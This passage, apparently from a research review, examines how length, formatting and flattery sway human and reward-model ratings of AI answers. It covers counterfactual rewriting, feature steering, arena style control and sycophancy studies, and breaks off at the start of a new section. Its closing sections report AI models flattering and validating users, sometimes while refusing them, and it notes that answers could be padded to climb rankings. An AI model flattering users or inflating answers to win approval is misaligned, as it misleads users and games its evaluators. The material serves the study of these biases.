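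### Why language models change more than one feature

A language model can rewrite thousands of answers much more cheaply than people can. However, it regenerates the whole text, so its usual spelling, vocabulary and tone can appear anywhere in the answer. Features also tend to occur together in ordinary writing, so a model that adds a compliment is likely to make the surrounding sentences warmer too.

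In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Students who revised their own essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. One student had argued that America might not be ready for the cars because their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks. A model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which reversed the student's reason.

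The models' changes were mostly in the same direction from essay to essay. This consistency matters more than the size of the changes, because a consistent shift would not average out over many pairs as random errors would.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, accept that rewrites are imperfect and try to make the imperfections cancel. For flattery, their method works like this:

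1. Label each answer as flattering or plain.
2. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the opposite label, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite its own version back to the original label.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the plain one's score from the flattering one's. The original's score plays no part.
5. Average the differences over all the answers.

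Suppose that flattery is worth 0.3 points, and that the rewriter always tidies the answer's grammar and layout, which is worth 0.5. A plain, untidy answer then goes through these versions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original: plain and untidy | 3.0 |
| First rewrite: flattering and tidy | 3.8 |
| Second rewrite: plain and tidy | 3.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives flattery an effect of 0.8 points, which wrongly includes the effect of tidying. Comparing the two rewrites gives the true effect, 0.3. When the original answer is flattering and untidy, a single rewrite underestimates the effect. The original scores 3.3 and its plain, tidy rewrite scores 3.5, so flattery appears to lower the score by 0.2 points. A second rewrite that restores the flattery scores 3.8, and the two rewrites again differ by 0.3.

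If the rewriter also cuts useful content worth 0.2 whenever it removes flattery, the second rewrite in the table falls to 3.3 and the estimated effect rises to 0.5. The two rewrites no longer share the same errors, so subtraction can't remove them.

The same fault may not distort the result when the original answer is flattering. The first rewrite loses the content and scores 3.3. If the second rewrite adds a compliment without restoring the content, it scores 3.6, and the difference is the correct 0.3. Analysts should therefore report results separately for originally plain and originally flattering answers. A gap between them can be a sign of this fault, although the effect of flattery may actually differ between the two groups.

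Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are right on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter may tidy some answers and not others, as long as it is equally likely to tidy when adding flattery and when removing it. The second is that the effects are additive, so that the score splits into two parts:

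$$R = R_1(\text{flattery, features the rewriter never changes}) + R_2(\text{features it may change})$$

If a compliment adds 0.3 to the score of an untidy answer but 0.1 to that of a tidy one, the score doesn't split this way. The method then gives 0.1 because both versions it compares are tidy, so we learn little from the result about the untidy answers that users received. The method works if both assumptions hold, but it may also work in some cases where they fail.

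### How well two rewrites work

To test the method on a feature with a known effect, Reber and colleagues took film reviews and added typos only to those that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. GPT-4o did the rewriting and corrected typos without being asked.

One review, which began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 when rewritten to begin with a consonant, and the same when rewritten again to begin with a vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Across the whole set, the estimates from single rewrites and from a simple comparison of averages got worse as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

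A second test used roughly 9,000 film reviews and a model that judges whether a text is positive, which length should barely affect. The researchers varied the mix of reviews until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The simple comparison then estimated a large effect of length, and single rewrites estimated a small negative one. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero for every mix. A third test used 5,148 AI answers. As the researchers made the helpful answers more complex, the estimated effect of helpfulness grew under the simple comparison but stayed nearly constant under two rewrites.

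These tests suit the method well. The rewriter corrects typos in both directions, and those corrections have nothing to do with a review's first letter, so the first assumption holds almost by design. That assumption is less safe for features that carry meaning. In one published example, the rewriter had to make a list of what a criminal justice degree offers more negative, and it changed what the degree was "able to" do into what it was "unable to" do. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. The method counts the whole difference as an effect of sentiment, even though the negative version contradicts the question instead of answering it.

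Some answers have no sensible version with the feature changed. For example, the rewriter turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one asking whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to look for such cases, and use only datasets in which the feature makes sense throughout. They acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

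For several leading reward models, the method gave much smaller effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than simple averages did, and larger effects for sentiment. Much of the apparent effect of length on these models' scores may therefore come from other features of long answers. All of these results are about reward models, so they don't estimate what people reward.

### Using rewrites with human raters

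A reward model always gives the same text the same score, and scoring costs almost nothing. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to produce both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews. People are more expensive and less consistent. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs by rewriting twice and showed people 100 pairs for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and a majority vote decided the result. For most of the features, the judges earned $1 per judgment.

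With 100 pairs, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,100 pairs. Majority voting also discards information, since a 2–1 vote counts the same as a 3–0 vote.

A researcher using this method with people would have to decide whether the same person sees both rewrites. Someone who sees two nearly identical answers side by side may notice the added compliment more than an ordinary user, who sees only one answer. Randomly assigning the two rewrites to different raters avoids this but requires more ratings, because differences between generous and strict raters no longer cancel out within each pair. Both designs require the two assumptions to hold for people's responses. A test on a reward model can't establish that a compliment and a tidy layout have additive effects on people.

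Comparing an edit with a paraphrase is an extra check on whether the edited feature caused the change in answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that a language model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender altered 14.1% of the answers, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias. The researchers liken the paraphrase to a placebo and have it change the same share of words as the edit under study. When they reanalysed an earlier medical study this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. A clear gender effect did remain in a test on guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

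In an experiment on flattery, the rewriter could paraphrase each plain answer without adding a compliment. If it also tidied the answer, the paraphrase in the earlier example would score 3.5. Subtracting that from the flattering rewrite's 3.8 gives the correct effect of 0.3. This method avoids asking the rewriter to remove flattery, which might also remove some content. It works only if paraphrasing and adding a compliment lead to the same amount of tidying, so the researcher should compare the two versions on length, formality and accuracy before showing them to anyone.

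### Steering a model along one feature

Instead of rewriting a finished answer, a researcher can change how the model writes it. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the numbers inside a language model while it produces text. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, combine this with statistical adjustment in the following steps:

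1. **Choose a feature.** Start with texts that carry a label, such as civil or uncivil. Find the sparse-autoencoder features that best distinguish the two groups, read their descriptions, and pick those that suit the research question.
2. **Steer.** Add the feature's direction to the model's internal numbers at each word. If a is the list of numbers, w the direction and α the strength, the new list is a + α‖a‖w, where ‖a‖ is the length of a.
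3. **Score the intensity.** Measure how closely the model's internal numbers point in the feature's direction, averaged over the text. A suitable feature becomes more intense in steady proportion to α. An unsuitable one may not respond at all, or may do so in a sudden jump.
4. **Score the coherence.** A second language model grades each text from 0 to 3 for fluency and relevance.
5. **Select.** Multiply the two scores for each feature, and prefer features that respond well without spoiling the text.
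6. **Estimate the effect.** Compare people's responses to high-intensity and low-intensity texts, after adjusting for the rest of the text.

The last step is necessary because steering also has side effects. In one example, a model played a city councillor replying to a resident who wanted to ban leaf blowers. Without steering, the councillor supported the ban. When the researchers steered the model towards insults at a moderate strength, the councillor didn't insult the resident but worried about the ban's effect on businesses. At a high strength, the councillor mocked the resident. If readers preferred the first reply to the last, they might have been responding to the insults or to the change of opinion.

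Adjusting for a full embedding brings back the overlap problem, because the embedding almost perfectly predicts whether the feature is present. Feldman and colleagues therefore remove the treatment signal from the embedding, a step they call residualisation. They predict each number in the embedding from the treatment alone and keep only the remainder. With a yes-or-no treatment, this means subtracting the average treated embedding from the embedding of each treated text, and doing the same within the untreated group. A simpler alternative is to drop the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. When steering works well, that direction carries much of the treatment signal.

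For their tests, they took 300 texts each from public comments at California council meetings, US political advertisements, and Reddit comments about social groups in the news. Three language models wrote replies under 25 strengths of steering for each feature, which came to 607,500 texts. No people rated them. The researchers simulated the ratings with a true average effect of 5, and measured how far the estimates missed it:

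| Model that wrote the texts | Average error, full embedding | Treatment signal removed | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Each correction greatly reduces the error, but the remaining error is still between a fifth and a third of the true effect. These figures exclude features with very low scores for intensity and coherence. For those features, removing the signal number by number failed with Qwen, giving an average error of 379. Dropping the first component gave an average error of 0.8 on the same texts.

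The simulated ratings also favour the researchers' method because they were generated from the residualised embeddings. Everything that affected ratings, apart from the treatment and random noise, was therefore still in the controls. In real data, the controls may not capture every side effect. Suppose that steering towards flattery makes every answer warmer by the same amount. Subtracting each group's average removes this difference from the embedding, so the analyst can no longer adjust for it and the estimate includes the effect of warmth. Neubrander and colleagues found the same weakness when they erased every trace of a feature from a description.

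Feldman and colleagues give a limit of 2Lδ for this kind of error, where δ is the most that treated and untreated texts with the same controls can differ in their other features, and L is the most that ratings can change per unit of that difference. For example, if the steered answers are at most 0.1 units warmer and a unit of warmth changes ratings by at most 1 point, the error is at most 0.2 points. But nobody can calculate δ from the data, because it includes features that no one has measured.

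### Choosing a design for an experiment on people

Rewriting and steering produce the texts, but a researcher also has to decide how many to use and who should read them. All the designs below assign people to conditions at random, so they differ only in the assumptions they require about the texts and the setting.

| Design | Assumption it relaxes | Assumption it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One text per condition | None about the texts | The two texts differ only in flattery, which has the same effect in other texts |
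| Many texts per condition | One text can represent all the others | Flattery doesn't vary with other features that affect ratings |
| Factorial | The features chosen for variation are unrelated to flattery and don't alter its effect | No other relevant feature changes along with flattery |
| System-prompt persona | People judge answers written for others as they judge their own | The persona changes nothing relevant except flattery |

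Using one text per condition can mislead even with many raters. Suppose texts with the same amount of flattery still differ in appeal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With one unrelated text in each condition, those differences alone give the estimated effect a standard error of about 0.7, even with a million raters. With 50 texts in each condition, the standard error falls to 0.1. Counterfactual pairs reduce it further, since both versions share most of what makes the text appealing. The human-edited design of Tierney and colleagues is therefore stronger than either a single careful pair or a large collection of unpaired texts.

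A factorial experiment varies several features independently. A researcher might write each answer in four versions: short and plain, short and flattering, long and plain, and long and flattering. Length then can't explain the average effect of flattery, and the researcher can see whether flattery raises approval more for short answers than for long ones. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of versions, so four features require 16.

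Testing 16 versions of an answer doesn't require many raters per version, because every rating helps estimate the average effect of flattery. If 1,600 people each rate one version, only 100 see each version, but 800 see flattery and 800 don't. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the average effect of flattery has a standard error of 0.05. The difference between its effects on short and long answers has a standard error of 0.10, so estimating it as precisely would take four times as many people. The average gives equal weight to short and long answers, so a company should reweight it to match the mix of lengths in its own flattering answers.

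The factorial design is hardest to carry out when features depend on each other. A writer can vary flattery and length independently fairly easily, but a flattering answer that is also cold may sound sarcastic. Raters would then respond to a combination that users never see.

Giving the model a persona allows realistic conversations but reduces the researchers' control. A system prompt, an instruction the developer places before the conversation, can tell the model to flatter the user throughout. Participants then ask their own questions and receive praise for their own work. But the instruction may also change the length, tone and content of every answer. Users reply differently to a flattering model, so by the fifth message the two groups may be discussing different things. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole persona, including how it changes the conversation.

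Steering can also be used in live conversations. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 70B to seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user. They chose steering over system prompts because it let them vary the strength in small steps and because participants could not easily talk the model out of its behaviour. In a preliminary study with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose steadily with steering strength, and there was no clear loss of coherence.

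The main experiments, with 3,534 people, crossed five strengths of the relationship-seeking persona with two kinds of topic and with whether the model remembered earlier conversations, for 20 combinations. Appeal peaked at a moderate strength, which a comparison of the two extremes would have missed. The design could show whether the effect depended on topic or memory, but it could not separate the effects of the persona's parts, which included humour, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experience. The persona also changed how personalised the model seemed, which the researchers had meant to vary separately. Among participants whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised on a 100-point scale.

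## Length and formatting

In most collections of human votes, people prefer longer answers to shorter ones more often than not, and prefer answers with bold text, headings and lists to plainer ones. Some of the preference for length may be deserved, because longer answers are often more complete. Length bias is only the approval beyond what the added content deserves.

The right length for an answer depends on the request. In the annotator guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human choices between AI answers, a bare "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose. Two answers of equal length to different requests can therefore get different verbosity scores. The guidelines also count an answer as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from insightful detail, so even these scores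 can't separate length bias from a justified preference for fuller answers.

### How style control works

Operators of public rankings deal with the problem through style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena, adding differences in style to the Bradley–Terry regression that turns votes into model scores:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

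Each model has a score β. The four z terms compare the two answers on length in tokens, headers, bold text and lists. Each starts as a relative difference,

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

where f is the length or the count, and LMSYS then rescales it so that the γ coefficients are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are nearly equal on this measure (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart (0.33), although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

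The coefficient for length was 0.249. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation of the relative difference had about 28% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. The formatting coefficients were only 0.019 to 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists are usually longer and the regression then attributed some of the effect of length to lists.

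The adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th in the ranking and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted scores as the preferences people would have if every answer had the same style. This causal claim holds only if nothing else that wins votes varies with length after the regression controls for the models and the formatting. LMSYS more carefully called the analysis observational and gave the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

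Style control can erase a real difference in quality, even when no voter cares about length. In an extreme case, suppose voters care only about completeness, and a complete answer beats an incomplete one three times out of four. Complete answers are 600 words long and incomplete ones are 200. Model A gives complete answers 80% of the time and model B 40%. Length then predicts the votes exactly as well as completeness does, so the regression assigns the whole effect to length and gives A and B the same adjusted score.

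If one model always writes long answers and always wins, its score β can account for the wins without γ. The regression therefore estimates γ mainly from votes in which the gap in length was larger or smaller than usual for those two models. It then uses γ to correct for their usual gap. This works if usual and unusual gaps of the same size have the same effect, but they may not. For example, a model may usually write more than a rival because it restates the question, but write far more than usual when a question needs more steps.

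Requests can distort the coefficients in other ways too. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone, using a language model to label the tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones in 54% of votes, probably, Arena suggests, because some users ask the chatbot to "roast" them. The tone coefficient averages over these requests and ordinary ones, just as the length coefficient averages over requests for an essay and requests for the date of an event.

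### What 137,293 French votes show

The most detailed analysis so far, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. It covers 137,293 decisive votes from French-language conversations, with 116 models in the main analysis. Some users kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers reconstructed the text on the screen at the moment of each vote and measured only that.

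All three versions of the regression include a score for every model. The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose for each standard deviation by which it exceeded the other answer on a given feature.

| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
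| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

The full model also includes measures of readability and sentence structure. On the same 127,092 votes, the coefficient for bold text was +20.4% with formatting alone and +11.0% in the full model. The drop therefore isn't explained by the full model's somewhat smaller sample, which excludes votes on answers that lacked a measurement.

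None of the three figures for bold text measures the effect of bold alone. The 27% includes any effect of the headers, lists and additional words that tend to accompany bold text, so it is closer to the effect of bold as it normally appears. The 11% is closer to an isolated effect, but it accounts only for the features that the researchers measured, which did not include correctness or completeness. An 11% rise in the odds is also modest, raising a 50% win rate to 52.6%.

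The 8.3% figure for length (95% interval 5.7 to 10.6) isn't comparable to the 28% from Chatbot Arena, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the raw difference in tokens, whereas LMSYS standardized the relative difference. The French regression also includes many more language measures that overlap with length.

The association between length and votes was much stronger for short answers than for long ones. When answers were shorter than the median, an additional standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning a vote, compared with only 6.3% when they were longer. We would expect this if longer answers win votes by adding missing content, since short answers are more likely to have left something out. Another possible explanation is that voters notice a difference in length more easily when both answers are short.

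Vocabulary variety had the strongest positive association in the full model. It is the share of distinct words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window moves through the answer, and is nearly unrelated to total length. Repetitive answers score low, so the result is some evidence that voters don't reward every kind of padding. Zilinskas and colleagues are cautious about calling it richness of vocabulary, because technical terms also raise the score. The association persisted, at +11.7% to +13.3%, when they removed common function words, removed capitalized words, or used another measure of variety.

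Formatting also mattered more in some settings than in others:

- When users voted after one exchange, a standard deviation of bold text went with 15.8% higher odds. After two or more exchanges, the figure was 3.1%. Voters may rely less on visible structure once they have other evidence about a model, but users decide for themselves whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.
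- Code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds on coding requests and 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. This explains how their overall effect could be close to zero.
- Bold text did best on requests for advice (+38.9%). On translations its estimate was negative, though too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The figures by type of request are rougher than the others, because the researchers sorted requests with keyword rules that nobody has validated.

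### Adjusted rankings did not track capability better

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten ranks or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA applies its own style control by default. On the live site in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked first with that control and 47th without it.

Such a jump doesn't prove that the adjustment works. Most people would expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top, but that expectation comes from other evaluations. Zilinskas and colleagues tested the adjustment properly by comparing the rankings with capability tests that don't use votes. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the arena and the test put the models in the same order.

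| Capability test | Models in common | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

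Adjusting the ranking for formatting lowered its agreement with all seven tests, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. The exception was Aider Polyglot, where the comparison uses ten models. If length and formatting mainly distorted the votes, removing their effects should have increased the agreement.

This doesn't show that adjustment makes a ranking worse. Every interval for the change from the raw ranking includes zero, and the tests overlap in what they measure, so the seven declines are not independent evidence. The Epoch comparison, which has the most models, does not include GPT-5.3 or the version of Mistral Medium that fell furthest on the live site.

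Models that voters prefer also tend to use more formatting (the correlation with the raw ratings is 0.60). If the most capable laboratories happen to train their models to use a lot of bold text, and voters are swayed by it, then the raw ranking would agree with capability tests partly by coincidence. Adjusting for formatting would lower that agreement even though it removed a real distortion. But the claim that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to capability still needs evidence, and the largest test so far provides none.

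### How much the length coefficient varies

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller than Chatbot Arena, but its coefficients can be compared with Chatbot Arena's because both analyses use the same four features and the same relative differences. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people at a conference and online voted on the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and trained it further, and visitors to a second arena voted on the new versions.

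| Votes | Length coefficient | 95% interval | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | none published | +28% |
| RSI Arena, first stage | 0.169 | −0.036 to 0.370 | +18% |
| RSI Arena, second stage | 0.394 | 0.242 to 0.559 | +48% |

The second coefficient from RSI Arena is more than twice the first, but the regressions used only 795 and 1,096 votes. The difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Both intervals also contain the 2024 value. Each coefficient is also measured per standard deviation of the length differences in its own set of votes, so the same preference for length gives a larger coefficient where those differences vary more.

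The formatting coefficients were even less stable. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.223 in the first stage and −0.007 in the second. Lists had coefficients of 0.294 and 0.222, compared with 0.031 in Chatbot Arena. When features usually appear together, the data contain little information about their separate effects, so a few hundred votes can change the coefficients.

Huang and colleagues also report that, without adjustment, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first stage. Its share rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The adjusted coefficient for length from the same stage can't be distinguished from zero, so much of the difference must come from which models wrote the long answers and how they formatted them. For example, one of the weakest models gave answers of fewer than 150 characters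 about a fifth of the time, and many such answers would probably lose because of their content.

Ratings of single answers show a similar pattern. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from the PRISM dataset, comparing answers to the same prompt. Answers one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on average on a scale from 1 to 100, a larger difference than for any of the eleven other features measured. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. The median answer was only 57 words long, which fits the French finding that length matters most among short answers.

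Later in these conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, an additional standard deviation of length was associated with an increase of only 1.84 points. The association may have been weaker because two answers from the same model are more likely to reflect the same knowledge than answers from different models. But the longer answer could still have been more complete.

Chen and colleagues also searched participants' written feedback for requests about length. They found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% had asked at least once for shorter ones, although the search rules missed most indirect requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. People are therefore aware of some of their preference for length and will state it, which makes that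 part hard to dismiss as a bias.

### Longer explanations make people more confident

All the results so far come from answers whose length nobody controlled. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, changed it on purpose. They showed 179 people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Each explanation came in three lengths:

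1. The long version was what the model wrote with no instruction about length. The median was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model.
2. The short version came from telling the model to use as few words as possible, and had a median of 24 to 34 words.
3. The shortest version gave the answer and how sure the model was, with no reasons at all, in about 9 words.

The researchers also varied the stated certainty ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure", "sure"), which made nine versions. Each person saw a question once, in one version, and every version appeared about equally often.

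Long explanations made people more confident in the answer than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than the bare statement. The Bayes factors for these two comparisons were 25 and more than 100, meaning the data were that many times more probable if length mattered than if it didn't. Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated a right answer as more probable than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the bare statement, where guessing gives 50%.

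This is good evidence that longer explanations cause unwarranted confidence in the answers, but not that they cause approval, because nobody rated how much they liked an answer or chose between two. A person can be sure that an answer is right and still find it tedious. Still, confidence might well lead to approval, since people in the PRISM data saw longer answers as more factual and informative.

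The experiment didn't isolate the number of words either, because long explanations also gave more reasons. People may reasonably find an answer with reasons more credible. The flat discrimination scores show only that these reasons didn't help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Few experiments measure approval

Almost no randomised studies measure how much people like the same content at different lengths, though a few come close.

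*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two versions of an AI system that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. Satisfaction ratings were positive for 76.5% of patients who used the standard version, 71.4% of those who used the concise version, and 62.0% of a control group. The standard version scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher than the concise one on all five survey questions, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The results are therefore consistent with either a small preference for length or no preference. The concise version may also have covered less information.

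In *tAIfa* (2025), an AI system wrote feedback for work teams and their members, and was instructed to write messages of different lengths. People rated the short messages lowest. They gave the highest ratings to medium-length messages for individuals and long ones for whole teams. Telling a model to write more also makes it give more advice, and the researchers interpreted the ratings as a preference for detail.

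In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time, but that answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then kept the excellent answer from a pair and had the model write the weaker one again, making it longer than the excellent answer by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new weaker answer would have about 1,400.

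Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of these comparisons before the change, and it won 43.7% after it. To divide its original advantage into a part associated with length (L) and a remainder (Q), the researchers assumed that reversing the gap reverses L and leaves Q alone:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The 95% interval for the remaining share is 6% to 57%.

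The experiment shows that asking a model for a longer answer can win over experts, but the researchers stress that their design can't separate length bias from better analysis. The lawyers may have been rewarding length itself, or they may have been responding to better analysis, since a model that has to write 1,400 words about a contract instead of 600 will probably find more issues to discuss.

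*ConCISE* (2025) already has pairs of answers close to what a test of length bias requires. GPT-4o rewrote answers about 50 Wikipedia pages with redundant phrases and filler, under instructions to keep every fact and add none. However, three annotators judged which answer was more concise, not which one they preferred, because the study was designed to validate a measure of conciseness.

### Distortion or information?

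The lawyers' first round of judgments offers some evidence that length distorts approval. They preferred the better answer about as often when it was a few hundred words longer (64%, in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps) as when it was well over a thousand words longer (66%, in the quarter with the largest). If they were rewarding the additional analysis, a much longer answer should have had a bigger advantage. Lawyers who assume that the longer document is more thorough would produce the flat pattern. The pattern isn't general, though, because in RSI Arena's votes the advantage grows with the gap.

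It is also doubtful that longer answers serve people better. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. Students with harder problems may have received longer replies, so this doesn't prove that length did harm. Operators also worry that developers could pad their answers to climb a ranking that rewards length, even if the long answers in today's data deserved their votes.

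The opposing argument is that fuller answers are often better, so a regression with no measure of completeness removes the benefit of completeness along with the bias. The capability tests, the stronger association among short answers and the requests for more detail all fit this view. The raw ranking errs the other way by keeping the bias along with the benefit. If the benefit and the bias are both positive and the coefficient is otherwise accurate, the score a model deserves is between its raw and adjusted scores. That is a good reason for arenas to publish both scores, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend.

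An experiment could settle how much of the coefficient is bias, which more votes of the same kind can't do. Formatting would be the easiest feature to test, because a program can remove the bold markers from an answer without changing any words, which gives a nearly perfect counterfactual pair. An arena could remove the bold from a randomly chosen answer in some of its contests and compare the win rates. LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment two years later.

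An arena could test the effect of length by lengthening the same answer in different ways, as an earlier section proposed. If added repetition won votes, that would be length bias. If only added detail won votes, style control would be removing information.

Both experiments need a realistic number of votes. If the effects are as large as the French coefficients, an 80% chance of detecting them would require about 2,900 decisive votes for bold text and 5,000 for length. Compar:IA collected more than 25 times the larger number.

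Even if bold text wins votes, this would not by itself show a bias, because bold text may help people read. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which visual cues in teaching materials, such as headings and emphasis, improved learning on average. Experimenters should therefore also measure how useful each version is to readers, for instance by testing how quickly they find the fact they need or whether they can answer a question about it afterwards. These measurements would help distinguish formatting that deserves its votes because it helps people find the answer from repetition that wins votes despite slowing them down.

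## Agreement and flattery

A sycophantic answer may agree with the user, praise them or their work, or validate their feelings, and it is often warm as well. Because these features usually occur together, sycophancy is harder to edit out of an answer than bold type. Randomised experiments show that people rate answers with more of these features above answers that criticise the user, but it is much harder to tell which of the features cause the higher ratings.

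### Four features that can occur apart

Suppose a user writes, "I told my sister not to bring her new boyfriend to my wedding. That was fair, wasn't it?" Each of these replies has one of the features without the other three:

| Feature | Reply |
|---|---|
| Agreement | "Yes, that was fair. You decide who is on the guest list." |
| Praise | "You describe the problem with real insight. The decision itself was unfair." |
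| Emotional validation | "Anyone would feel torn about this. It was still unfair to her." |
| Warmth | "Hello, and thanks for writing! I'd call it unfair, but I'm happy to help you put it right." |

Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on the facts. Agreeing that a decision was fair is deserved if it was fair, and praising a user's insight is deserved if the user showed insight. Warmth isn't a claim about the user, so it can't be undeserved in the same way.

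An answer can validate a user while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply reassures the user by contradicting them, so a study that counted only agreement with stated claims would miss it.

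Real models also flatter people while refusing their requests. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) used a Gemini model to score 8,830 answers from eight Gemini models to prompts designed to invite sycophancy. Of these answers, 19% counted as refusals but still scored at least 3 out of 5 for sycophancy. When one user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office for tax purposes, the model offered to "validate the spirit of your protest" before declining to back the claim. Without special instructions, the models averaged a sycophancy score of 3.27 on prompts that asked for praise and 1.72 on prompts that asked for help with something unethical.

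Keough collected no data on approval, so the audit shows only that the features can occur separately in practice and that they are hard to label. Four AI judges scored a sample of 1,200 answers. Their highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 0.14 points on answers free of sycophancy and 1.66 points on moderately sycophantic ones. Language models' labels of sycophancy are therefore likely to be least reliable in the middle of the scale, where a fifth of the answers in this audit fell.

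### Matching the user's views in preference data

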